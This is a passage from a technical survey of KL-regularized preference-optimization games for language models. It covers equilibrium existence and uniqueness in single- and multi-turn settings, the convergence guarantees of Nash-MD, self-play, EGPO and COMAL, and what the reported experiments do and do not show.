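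The third assumption, an approximate Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, takes the place of convexity by ensuring that training can stall only where switching to another policy would gain little. Their basic self-play method also requires τm to be at least G². The circle shows why the inequality isn't enough by itself. Its gradient never vanishes, so the inequality holds for a small m with no error term, but at τ = 0.1, τm is less than a hundredth of G².

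Tiapkin and colleagues verify their conditions in two cases. The first is a softmax with a separate parameter for each response, which is essentially the unrestricted game in different coordinates. The second is a wider family of parametrizations, where the error term depends on how well the network can approximate the functions it needs. For a transformer of fixed size, the conditions remain assumptions.

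### Why conversations need a new argument

Lang and colleagues study conversations in which the model takes several turns. A *state* is the dialogue so far. After each turn the model adds, a user replies at random with fixed probabilities. After the last turn, a judge compares the whole conversation with one that the rival policy had separately with the same kind of user.

Treating every turn as a separate prompt, with its own judge and its own unique equilibrium, ignores that the value of a turn depends on what comes later. Lang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks for more details instead of answering, which a judge can hardly assess without seeing how the user responds. They tested the difference with one model playing a teacher and another playing a student. An automated judge preferred the teacher trained on comparisons of whole conversations to one trained for a Nash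 equilibrium on comparisons of single turns, with an average preference of 0.72. The student and the judge were both language models, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be with people.

The penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole conversations. The user's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio, so the penalty equals the expected sum of the per-turn KL divergences over the states that the policy visits.

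The difficulty is that averaging two policies turn by turn doesn't average their distributions over conversations. Suppose the model recommends plan A or plan B in its first turn and gives instructions for A or B in its second. A conversation whose instructions match the recommendation always beats one whose instructions don't, and all other pairs tie. One policy always chooses A and another always chooses B, so each policy's instructions always match its recommendation. Their turn-by-turn average chooses each plan with probability 1/2 at each turn, regardless of what it recommended, so the instructions don't match the recommendation in half of its conversations.

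Suppose the reference also chooses evenly at every turn, τ = 0.1, and the opponent always recommends A and explains B. If we ignore the opponent's penalty, each of the original policies has a payoff of 1 − 0.1 × 2 log 2 ≈ 0.861. The turn-by-turn average has no penalty, but its payoff is only 0.75. If the payoff were concave in the policy, the average would get at least 0.861. It is therefore not concave, and the usual form of Sion's theorem doesn't apply.

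### The repair

Lang and colleagues replace the turn-by-turn average with a different mixture. Let ρ₁(x) and ρ₂(x) be the probabilities that policies π₁ and π₂ reach state x. To mix the policies with weights c and 1 − c, use

π_c(y|x) = [cρ₁(x)π₁(y|x) + (1 − c)ρ₂(x)π₂(y|x)] / [cρ₁(x) + (1 − c)ρ₂(x)].

The formula gives the same behavior as secretly tossing a coin before the conversation to select one policy, then following that policy throughout. At each state, the weight on π₁ is the probability that the toss selected π₁, given that the conversation has reached that state. At a state that neither policy reaches, any choice works.

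In the example, the mixed policy recommends each plan half the time. After recommending A, it explains A, because only the first policy recommends A. Its explanation therefore always matches its recommendation. Its penalty is zero at the first turn and 0.1 × log 2 at the second, so its payoff is 0.931, higher than that of either original policy.

The general proof has three steps. First, the mixed policy reaches every state with probability cρ₁(x) + (1 − c)ρ₂(x). This is true at the start, where both policies begin in the same state. If it holds at one turn, substituting the formula for π_c shows that it holds at the next. Second, the win rate is a sum over final states weighted by the probability of reaching them, so the mixed policy's win rate against any opponent is exactly the average of the two original ones. Third, the KL divergence at each state is convex, so the mixed policy's total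 penalty is at most the average penalty. Together these steps give

J(π_c, π') ≥ cJ(π₁, π') + (1 − c)J(π₂, π') for every π'.

Lang and colleagues call a game with this property, and its mirror image for the other player, *concave-convexlike*. Ordinary concavity requires the inequality to hold for the straight-line average of the two policies, whereas this property only requires that *some* policy satisfy it. Sion's 1958 paper contains a more general minimax theorem that assumes only this weaker property, compactness and semicontinuity. The max-min and the min-max are therefore equal, and the earlier symmetry argument gives a symmetric equilibrium. As with single responses, the proof requires the players to avoid turns that the reference excludes.

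The repair also requires the model's input to include the current state. If the model's recommendation is no longer in its context window, the input doesn't indicate which policy the imaginary coin flip selected. The model's choices at the two turns must then be independent, and policies with this restriction form another non-convex class. The state can be a summary of the dialogue, as long as it includes everything in the dialogue that the user's next reply and the judge's final verdict depend on.

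### Uniqueness at reachable states

Lang and colleagues prove uniqueness using their training algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO). It produces a sequence of policies, and they prove that the KL divergence from an equilibrium policy to these policies goes to zero. Although the theorem refers to "the" Nash equilibrium, the argument isn't circular, because the proof uses only the fact that an equilibrium policy gets at least 1/2 against every policy in the sequence. The proof therefore applies to every equilibrium. The algorithm's steps don't depend on which equilibrium we consider, and a single sequence can't converge to two different distributions at the same state, so any two equilibria agree at every state that both reach.

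It remains to check that they reach the same states. At equilibrium, each turn satisfies a version of the fixed-point equation,

π*(y|x) proportional to μ(y|x) exp(Q(x, y)/τ),

where Q(x, y) is the expected final score against π* after the model gives turn y in state x, minus the penalties for later turns. As with single responses, every equilibrium therefore uses exactly the turns that μ allows, so it reaches exactly the states that μ reaches.

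There is a shorter route that needs no algorithm. Against a fixed opponent, we can find the best reply by working backwards from the last turn, and the single-response identity holds at each state along the way. Adding it up over a conversation gives

J(w, v) = 1/2 − τ KL(w‖v)

for any policy w and any symmetric equilibrium policy v, where the KL divergence is now between distributions over conversations. Kang's uniqueness proof then applies unchanged. With finitely many turns and states, the best reply also varies continuously with the opponent's policy, so Brouwer's theorem gives another proof of existence without the special mixture.

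Nash equilibrium does not determine what the policy does at states that neither player ever reaches. If the user in the training game never becomes abusive, an equilibrium policy may respond to abuse in any way. We could remove this freedom by requiring the fixed-point equation to hold at every state, reachable or not, but that is a stronger condition than Nash equilibrium.

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this stronger requirement into its definition, for a different kind of game. Its two players act in the same state at the same time, and their actions together determine the next state and a reward. At the last step, each state is a small regularized game with a unique equilibrium. The value of that game becomes part of the payoff one step earlier, and so on back to the start. This backward induction doesn't solve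 the conversation game, where the players talk to separate users and a conversation's score depends on the rival's whole distribution of conversations, including those that differ from the first turn onward.

### A single response as a sequence of tokens

Lang and colleagues point out that their theorem also covers a single response that the model writes token by token. Each token is a turn, the state is the text so far, and there is no user. The penalties for the tokens add up to the KL divergence for the whole response, so the equilibrium is the same as before. What the theorem adds is a unique next-token distribution after every beginning that the reference can produce. We can read it off the fixed-point equation for whole responses:

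π*(t|s) proportional to μ(t|s) E[exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)],

where t is the next token, s is the text so far, and the expectation is over complete responses y that the reference would write after s and t.

The exponential in the formula gives most weight to the best ways of finishing the response, which makes sense when the model can choose among them. The model can't choose the user's reply, so in a conversation Q takes an ordinary average over replies. Suppose a chatbot can either answer directly, with a score of 0.6, or ask a question and let the user's reply end the conversation. Half the time the user replies helpfully and the score is 0.9, and otherwise it is 0.1. If μ gives both options probability 1/2 and τ = 0.1, asking is worth 0.5, and the equilibrium policy answers directly 73% of the time. If a trainer mistakenly treated the user's reply as the model's own text, asking would be worth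 about 0.83, and the policy would answer directly only 9% of the time.

Mixing token by token causes a similar problem within a single response. Munos and colleagues analyse an algorithm whose opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, formed by multiplying powers of their probabilities for whole responses and rescaling. Their implementation mixes the next-token probabilities instead, because rescaling over all possible responses takes too much computation. The two opponents differ because the token version rescales at every token by an amount that depends on the text so far. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

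## What training algorithms need from uniqueness

A theorem that a policy converges to the equilibrium of a game requires that equilibrium to be unique, which the KL penalty guarantees. Without the penalty, an algorithm may still converge, but which equilibrium it reaches depends partly on its starting policy and sometimes on its settings.

### Nash-MD step by step

Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD. The MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that improve a policy in steps and use a measure such as the KL divergence to keep each step short. Let πₜ be the policy after t steps and η the step size. Nash-MD first pulls the policy slightly towards the reference:

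νₜ(y) proportional to πₜ(y)^(1 − ητ) μ(y)^(ητ).

It then raises the probability of responses that do well against this mixture:

πₜ₊₁(y) proportional to νₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ νₜ)).

The convergence proof combines two inequalities that hold for every policy π, whether or not it is an equilibrium. The first covers the mixing step:

KL(π‖νₜ) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π‖πₜ) + ητ[KL(π‖μ) − KL(νₜ‖μ)].

The second covers the improvement step:

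KL(π‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π‖νₜ) + η[1/2 − P(π ≻ νₜ)] + 2η².

Adding them turns the win rate and the two penalties into the payoff of the regularized game:

KL(π‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π‖πₜ) + η[1/2 − J(π, νₜ)] + 2η².

Only now do we set π equal to the equilibrium policy π*. It gets at least 1/2 against every policy, including νₜ, so the bracket is at most zero and

KL(π*‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*‖πₜ) + 2η².

Each step therefore shrinks the distance to equilibrium by the factor 1 − ητ and adds an error of at most 2η². With a constant step size, the bound levels off at 2η/τ. To remove this floor, Munos and colleagues let the step size fall as 2/(τ(t + 2)), and induction on t then gives

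KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps.

The starting policy doesn't appear in this bound. At the first step ητ = 1, so the mixture equals μ and π₁ is the best reply to μ, whatever policy training started from.

### Why convergence of the policy requires a single target

The proof never assumes that π* is unique, so it works for any equilibrium policy. Since one sequence can't converge to two policies, the proof implies uniqueness, as does the multi-turn proof from Lang and colleagues.

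If τ = 0, the factor 1 − ητ becomes 1. The inequality then guarantees only that the distance to each maximal lottery rises by at most 2η² per step, which can be true however many maximal lotteries there are.

Weaker kinds of convergence don't require a unique equilibrium. For ordinary mirror descent, the standard guarantee is that the *average* of all the policies so far becomes hard to beat, with an error proportional to 1/√T after T steps. The proof relies on the value of the game, which is 1/2 at every equilibrium. The current policy may keep cycling, so to use the average, a developer would have to store the past models and sample from them, which Munos and colleagues consider impractical for language models.

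Convergence of the payoff is also weaker than convergence of the policy. If two responses tie and there is no KL penalty, a policy can keep shifting probability between them forever without becoming exploitable. In the regularized game, Kang's identity gives J(π*, π) = 1/2 + τ KL(π‖π*), so if no rival policy gets more than 1/2 + ε against π, then KL(π‖π*) is at most ε/τ. A small payoff gap therefore guarantees that π is close to the equilibrium π* only when the gap is small compared with τ.

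### The rate at small penalties

At τ = 0.008, the Nash-MD bound is 125,000/(T + 1). It doesn't limit the L1 distance until it falls below 2, which takes about 62,500 steps. After 10,000 steps, which is how long Munos and colleagues trained their RLHF baseline, the bound is still 12.5.

Other algorithms, including plain self-play, have much better guarantees for the same target. Self-play performs the same update as Nash-MD but scores responses against πₜ instead of νₜ. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) proves that its latest policy converges if the steps are small enough, which Munos and colleagues didn't expect even with a separate parameter for every response. For η up to τ/(τ² + 0.5), each step shrinks the KL divergence by the factor 1 − ητ/2, with no added error. The limit on η matters because at η = 1/τ self-play becomes the repeated best reply that spirals away from equilibrium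 in the three-response cycle.

EGPO, from Zhou and colleagues, damps the cycling by taking a trial step against the current policy, then returning to the starting point and taking the real step against the trial policy. With exact win rates, the KL divergence shrinks by the factor 1 − ητ per step and again converges to zero.

Their theorem limits η to 1/(τ + 2n + 1) for n responses, which would make the rate useless for text. This dependence on n appears avoidable. The proof bounds an interaction between policies by the largest row sum of the preference table, which can be as large as n. The largest single entry, which is at most 1, is enough. With that change, the same proof allows η up to 1/(τ + 3) for any number of responses.

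The table gives the number of steps after which each bound guarantees a KL divergence of at most 0.01, starting from the reference. The EGPO column uses the larger step size.

| τ | Nash-MD | Self-play | EGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80,000 | 630 | 190 |
| 0.008 | 12.5 million | 137,000 | 3,300 |
| 0.001 | 800 million | 10.8 million | 32,000 |

These guarantees apply to exact updates and do not predict running time. Each EGPO step also requires two rounds of comparisons. The equilibrium is unique in every row, but the work needed to find it grows quickly as τ falls.

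### Methods that aim at the unregularized game

A developer who wants a policy that no rival beats in direct comparisons has to remove the effect of the KL penalty. COMAL, the algorithm from Liu and colleagues, does this by repeatedly solving the regularized game and making the solution the new reference policy, and it need not reduce the penalty strength. Each round relies on the uniqueness theorem, which guarantees that the regularized game has only one solution, but the unregularized game that COMAL ultimately solves may have many equilibria.

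Liu and colleagues prove that the policies converge to an equilibrium of the unregularized game, provided that some equilibrium uses exactly the responses that the initial policy uses. Their theorem doesn't identify which equilibrium, but we can work it out. In each round, the fixed-point equation has the previous policy as its reference, so for any maximal lottery ρ,

KL(ρ‖πₜ₊₁) = KL(ρ‖πₜ) − P(ρ ≻ πₜ₊₁)/τ + log Z.

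If some maximal lottery uses every response, then by complementary slackness every response scores exactly 1/2 against every maximal lottery. So P(ρ ≻ πₜ₊₁) is 1/2 for every maximal lottery ρ, and each step changes the distances to all of them by the same amount. The one closest at the start therefore stays closest, and since the distance to one of them goes to zero in the limit, it must be that one. So COMAL converges to the information projection of its *initial* policy, whatever the value of τ.

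The regularized equilibrium approaches the same policy when the reference stays fixed at the initial policy and τ falls to zero. R-NaD, the solver Leal tested, also resets its reference. If R-NaD solves each round exactly, the argument supports Leal's conjecture for games of this kind.

Chen and colleagues reach the same equilibrium without solving a game in each round. Their algorithm, optimistic multiplicative weights, takes a trial step as if the next opponent will resemble the last one, then updates the policy using scores against the trial policy. Earlier proofs of fast convergence assumed a unique equilibrium. Chen and colleagues need only an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. Under that condition, the information projection of the policy onto the set of equilibria stays the same throughout training, so the limit can be identified in advance.

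After an initial phase that may oscillate, the KL divergence falls exponentially. The rate is proportional to the cube of the smallest probability in the target equilibrium, so if the rarest response has probability 0.001, the rate contains a factor of one in a billion. The bound on the length of the initial phase can grow with the inverse sixth power of the smallest probability.

Chen and colleagues justify their theorem by saying that preference matrices typically have infinitely many equilibria. Brandl's result shows that this is false for margins drawn from a smooth distribution, though it may well be true for judges that produce ties. The assumption that replaces uniqueness is also very demanding, because it requires every response the model can produce, including gibberish, to win exactly half its comparisons with the equilibrium. Among the random games Brandl studied, about one in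 a thousand of those with 11 responses meets this requirement.

Without this assumption, the limit can depend on more than the starting policy. Suppose that a beats b and b beats c, each with probability 0.75, while a and c tie. The maximal lotteries over (a, b, c) are then (s, 0, 1 − s) for every s from 1/2 to 1. The table gives the limiting probability of a when the initial policy is uniform. The last two rows come from COMAL's update rule, the first by numerical iteration at τ = 0.1 and the second by a calculation with vanishingly small steps.

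| Method | Probability of a |
|---|---|
| Fixed uniform reference, τ falling to zero | 0.5 |
| COMAL, τ = 0.1 | 0.77 |
| COMAL, very large τ | 0.87 |

While b is still in use, a gains on c because a beats b and c loses to b. A large τ makes each round's step small, so b stays in use longer. In this example, τ therefore affects which equilibrium the developer gets as well as the speed of training.

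### Self-play with a neural network

The rates so far assume that each response's probability can be adjusted freely. When a network's parameters determine the policy, Tiapkin and colleagues need τm ≥ G² to prove that self-play converges. As before, G limits how fast the policy can change with the parameters, and m measures how strongly the gradient signals that a rival could still gain.

The condition ensures that the benefit of a training step exceeds the loss it causes by changing the opponent. Let E be the most that any rival can gain against the current policy, g the gradient and γ the learning rate. For a small step, the benefit is about γ‖g‖², which is at least γ‖g‖√(2mE). But the opponent is a copy of the policy, so the step also changes the opponent and the best reply to it. The proof limits the resulting loss to about γ‖g‖G√(E/τ)/2. The factor γ‖g‖√E appears in both bounds and cancels,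 so the step is sure to help if τm is large enough relative to G².

With exact gradients, E then falls exponentially to a level that depends on how well the network can represent the required policies. For a softmax with one parameter per response, the condition becomes a lower limit on τ that depends on the smallest reference probability, which is tiny for text.

Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the condition is necessary or an artifact of their proof. They later say that an experiment in which E sometimes rose during self-play directly demonstrates that it is necessary. That claim seems too strong, since a policy that spirals inwards can temporarily become easier to exploit and still converge.

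The remedy is to add a second penalty that holds the policy near a recent version of itself. This makes each subproblem as stable as a game with a larger τ, and the theorem no longer needs the condition. The method resembles COMAL but keeps the penalty towards the original reference, so its target is still the unique regularized equilibrium, not one that depends on the starting policy.

### Synthetic games

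In small games, researchers can calculate how far a policy is from equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues used ten responses with random win rates and exact updates, at τ = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They measured the regularized duality gap, which is twice the most that any rival policy can gain. EGPO's gap fell exponentially, as the theorem predicts, and it was among the fastest methods at each τ. Self-play did about as well at the larger values of τ. At τ = 0.001, a policy with a gap of 10⁻⁶, the smallest they plotted, must be within an L1 distance of 0.03 from equilibrium.

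Nash-MD levelled off at a larger gap. Zhou and colleagues take this as confirmation of the Nash-MD theorem, but they held the reference's weight in the mixture at 0.125, whereas the theorem sets it to ητ. A fixed point of their version is the best reply to the mixture rather than to itself, so it usually isn't the equilibrium. In the three-response cycle with μ = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and τ = 0.1, their version settles at about (0.419, 0.359, 0.222) instead of (0.419, 0.352, 0.229). Smaller learning rates wouldn't remove this error.

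Liu and colleagues tested methods on three responses that beat one another in a cycle, with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and measured how exploitable each policy was in the *unregularized* game. COMAL's exploitability fell to roughly 10⁻¹¹. Three other methods, including iterative versions of direct preference optimization, cycled away from the equilibrium. A fourth, INPO, converged but stayed exploitable by a constant amount because it targets the regularized equilibrium. The unregularized game has only one equilibrium, (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), so the experiment doesn't test which equilibrium COMAL selects when there are several.

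Tiapkin and colleagues trained networks on a game whose prompts are random matrices, and averaged the regularized exploitability over 25 random seeds. Their method, Nash Prox, ended with the lowest exploitability when its second penalty was ten times as strong as the first. EGPO's trial step, which works well in small tables, wasn't enough to stabilize the network.

### Language models

In their language model experiments, all three papers report win rates, which don't measure closeness to an equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model at τ = 0.1. EGPO's best checkpoint beat the reference in 77.4% of comparisons, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD. A third method, MPO, did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference but beat Nash-MD head to head, so a ranking by win rate depends on the opponent.

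Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 rounds and updated COMAL's reference policy every six rounds. COMAL won at least 60.2% of comparisons with every other trained model. Iterative IPO, one of those models, did better against the original model, winning 94.2% of comparisons to COMAL's 90.4%. The same judge supplied the training signal and scored these comparisons. Tiapkin and colleagues used a separate, larger judge for evaluation, and Nash Prox beat all their baselines, but they left out Nash-MD and EGPO because of the compute they required.

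Win rates can show that a policy is not an unregularized equilibrium. INPO's policy lost 64.2% of its comparisons with COMAL's, so it can't be one. But it could still be the regularized equilibrium that INPO targets, because a policy far from the reference may beat that equilibrium. COMAL's win rate also doesn't show that it reached the unregularized equilibrium it targets, since a policy that nobody trained might beat it.

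A more direct test is available for the regularized game. At equilibrium, every pair of responses satisfies

log[π(y)μ(y')/(π(y')μ(y))] = [P(y ≻ π) − P(y' ≻ π)]/τ.

A developer can calculate the left side from the two models and estimate the right side by having the judge compare each of y and y' with fresh samples from π. EGPO's training loss is already an average of the squared difference between the two sides. The test is feasible at τ = 0.1, where an error of 0.01 in a win rate shifts the right side by 0.1, but at τ = 0.008 the same error shifts it by 1.25.

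### The same policy, the same weights and the same result twice

Uniqueness applies to the policy and not to the network's weights, because different weights can give identical outputs. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. The low-rank adapters that Zhou and colleagues and Tiapkin and colleagues trained can also store the same weight change in many ways. An adapter stores the change as a product BA of two matrices, and replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A leaves the product the same for any invertible R. Two networks can therefore reach the same equilibrium policy with very different weights, and averaging those weights may give a different policy.

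If two training runs both end within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the same equilibrium, the L1 distance between their policies is at most 0.28, so the policies differ in at most 14% of their probability. A small payoff gap doesn't guarantee that the policies are similar. Suppose that two wordings tie, the reference is uniform and τ = 0.008. If one policy always gives the first wording and the other always gives the second, they never agree, yet no rival gets more than 0.5055 against either in the regularized game.

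Noise can also make runs end at different policies. When win rates are estimates with variance σ², the EGPO bound gains a term of 4σ² log(3n)/τ that doesn't shrink with more training. With ten responses and τ = 0.008, keeping this term below 0.01 requires about 42,500 judgments per response at every evaluation. The real requirement is probably much lower, because small steps average out noise, an effect the bound doesn't account for.

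The experiments provide little evidence on agreement between runs. The 25 seeds in the synthetic game from Tiapkin and colleagues show how much exploitability varies, but not how far apart the policies are. The language-model tables compare different algorithms, not repeated runs of the same one. Even a tie between two runs would not show that they had found the same policy. On Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues found that iterative IPO won 50.4% of its comparisons with INPO, a different algorithm. In the square, a model that gives only a or c ties exactly with one that gives only b or d. To measure agreement, a developer would have to repeat training with new random seeds and compare the probabilities that the models assign to the same responses.
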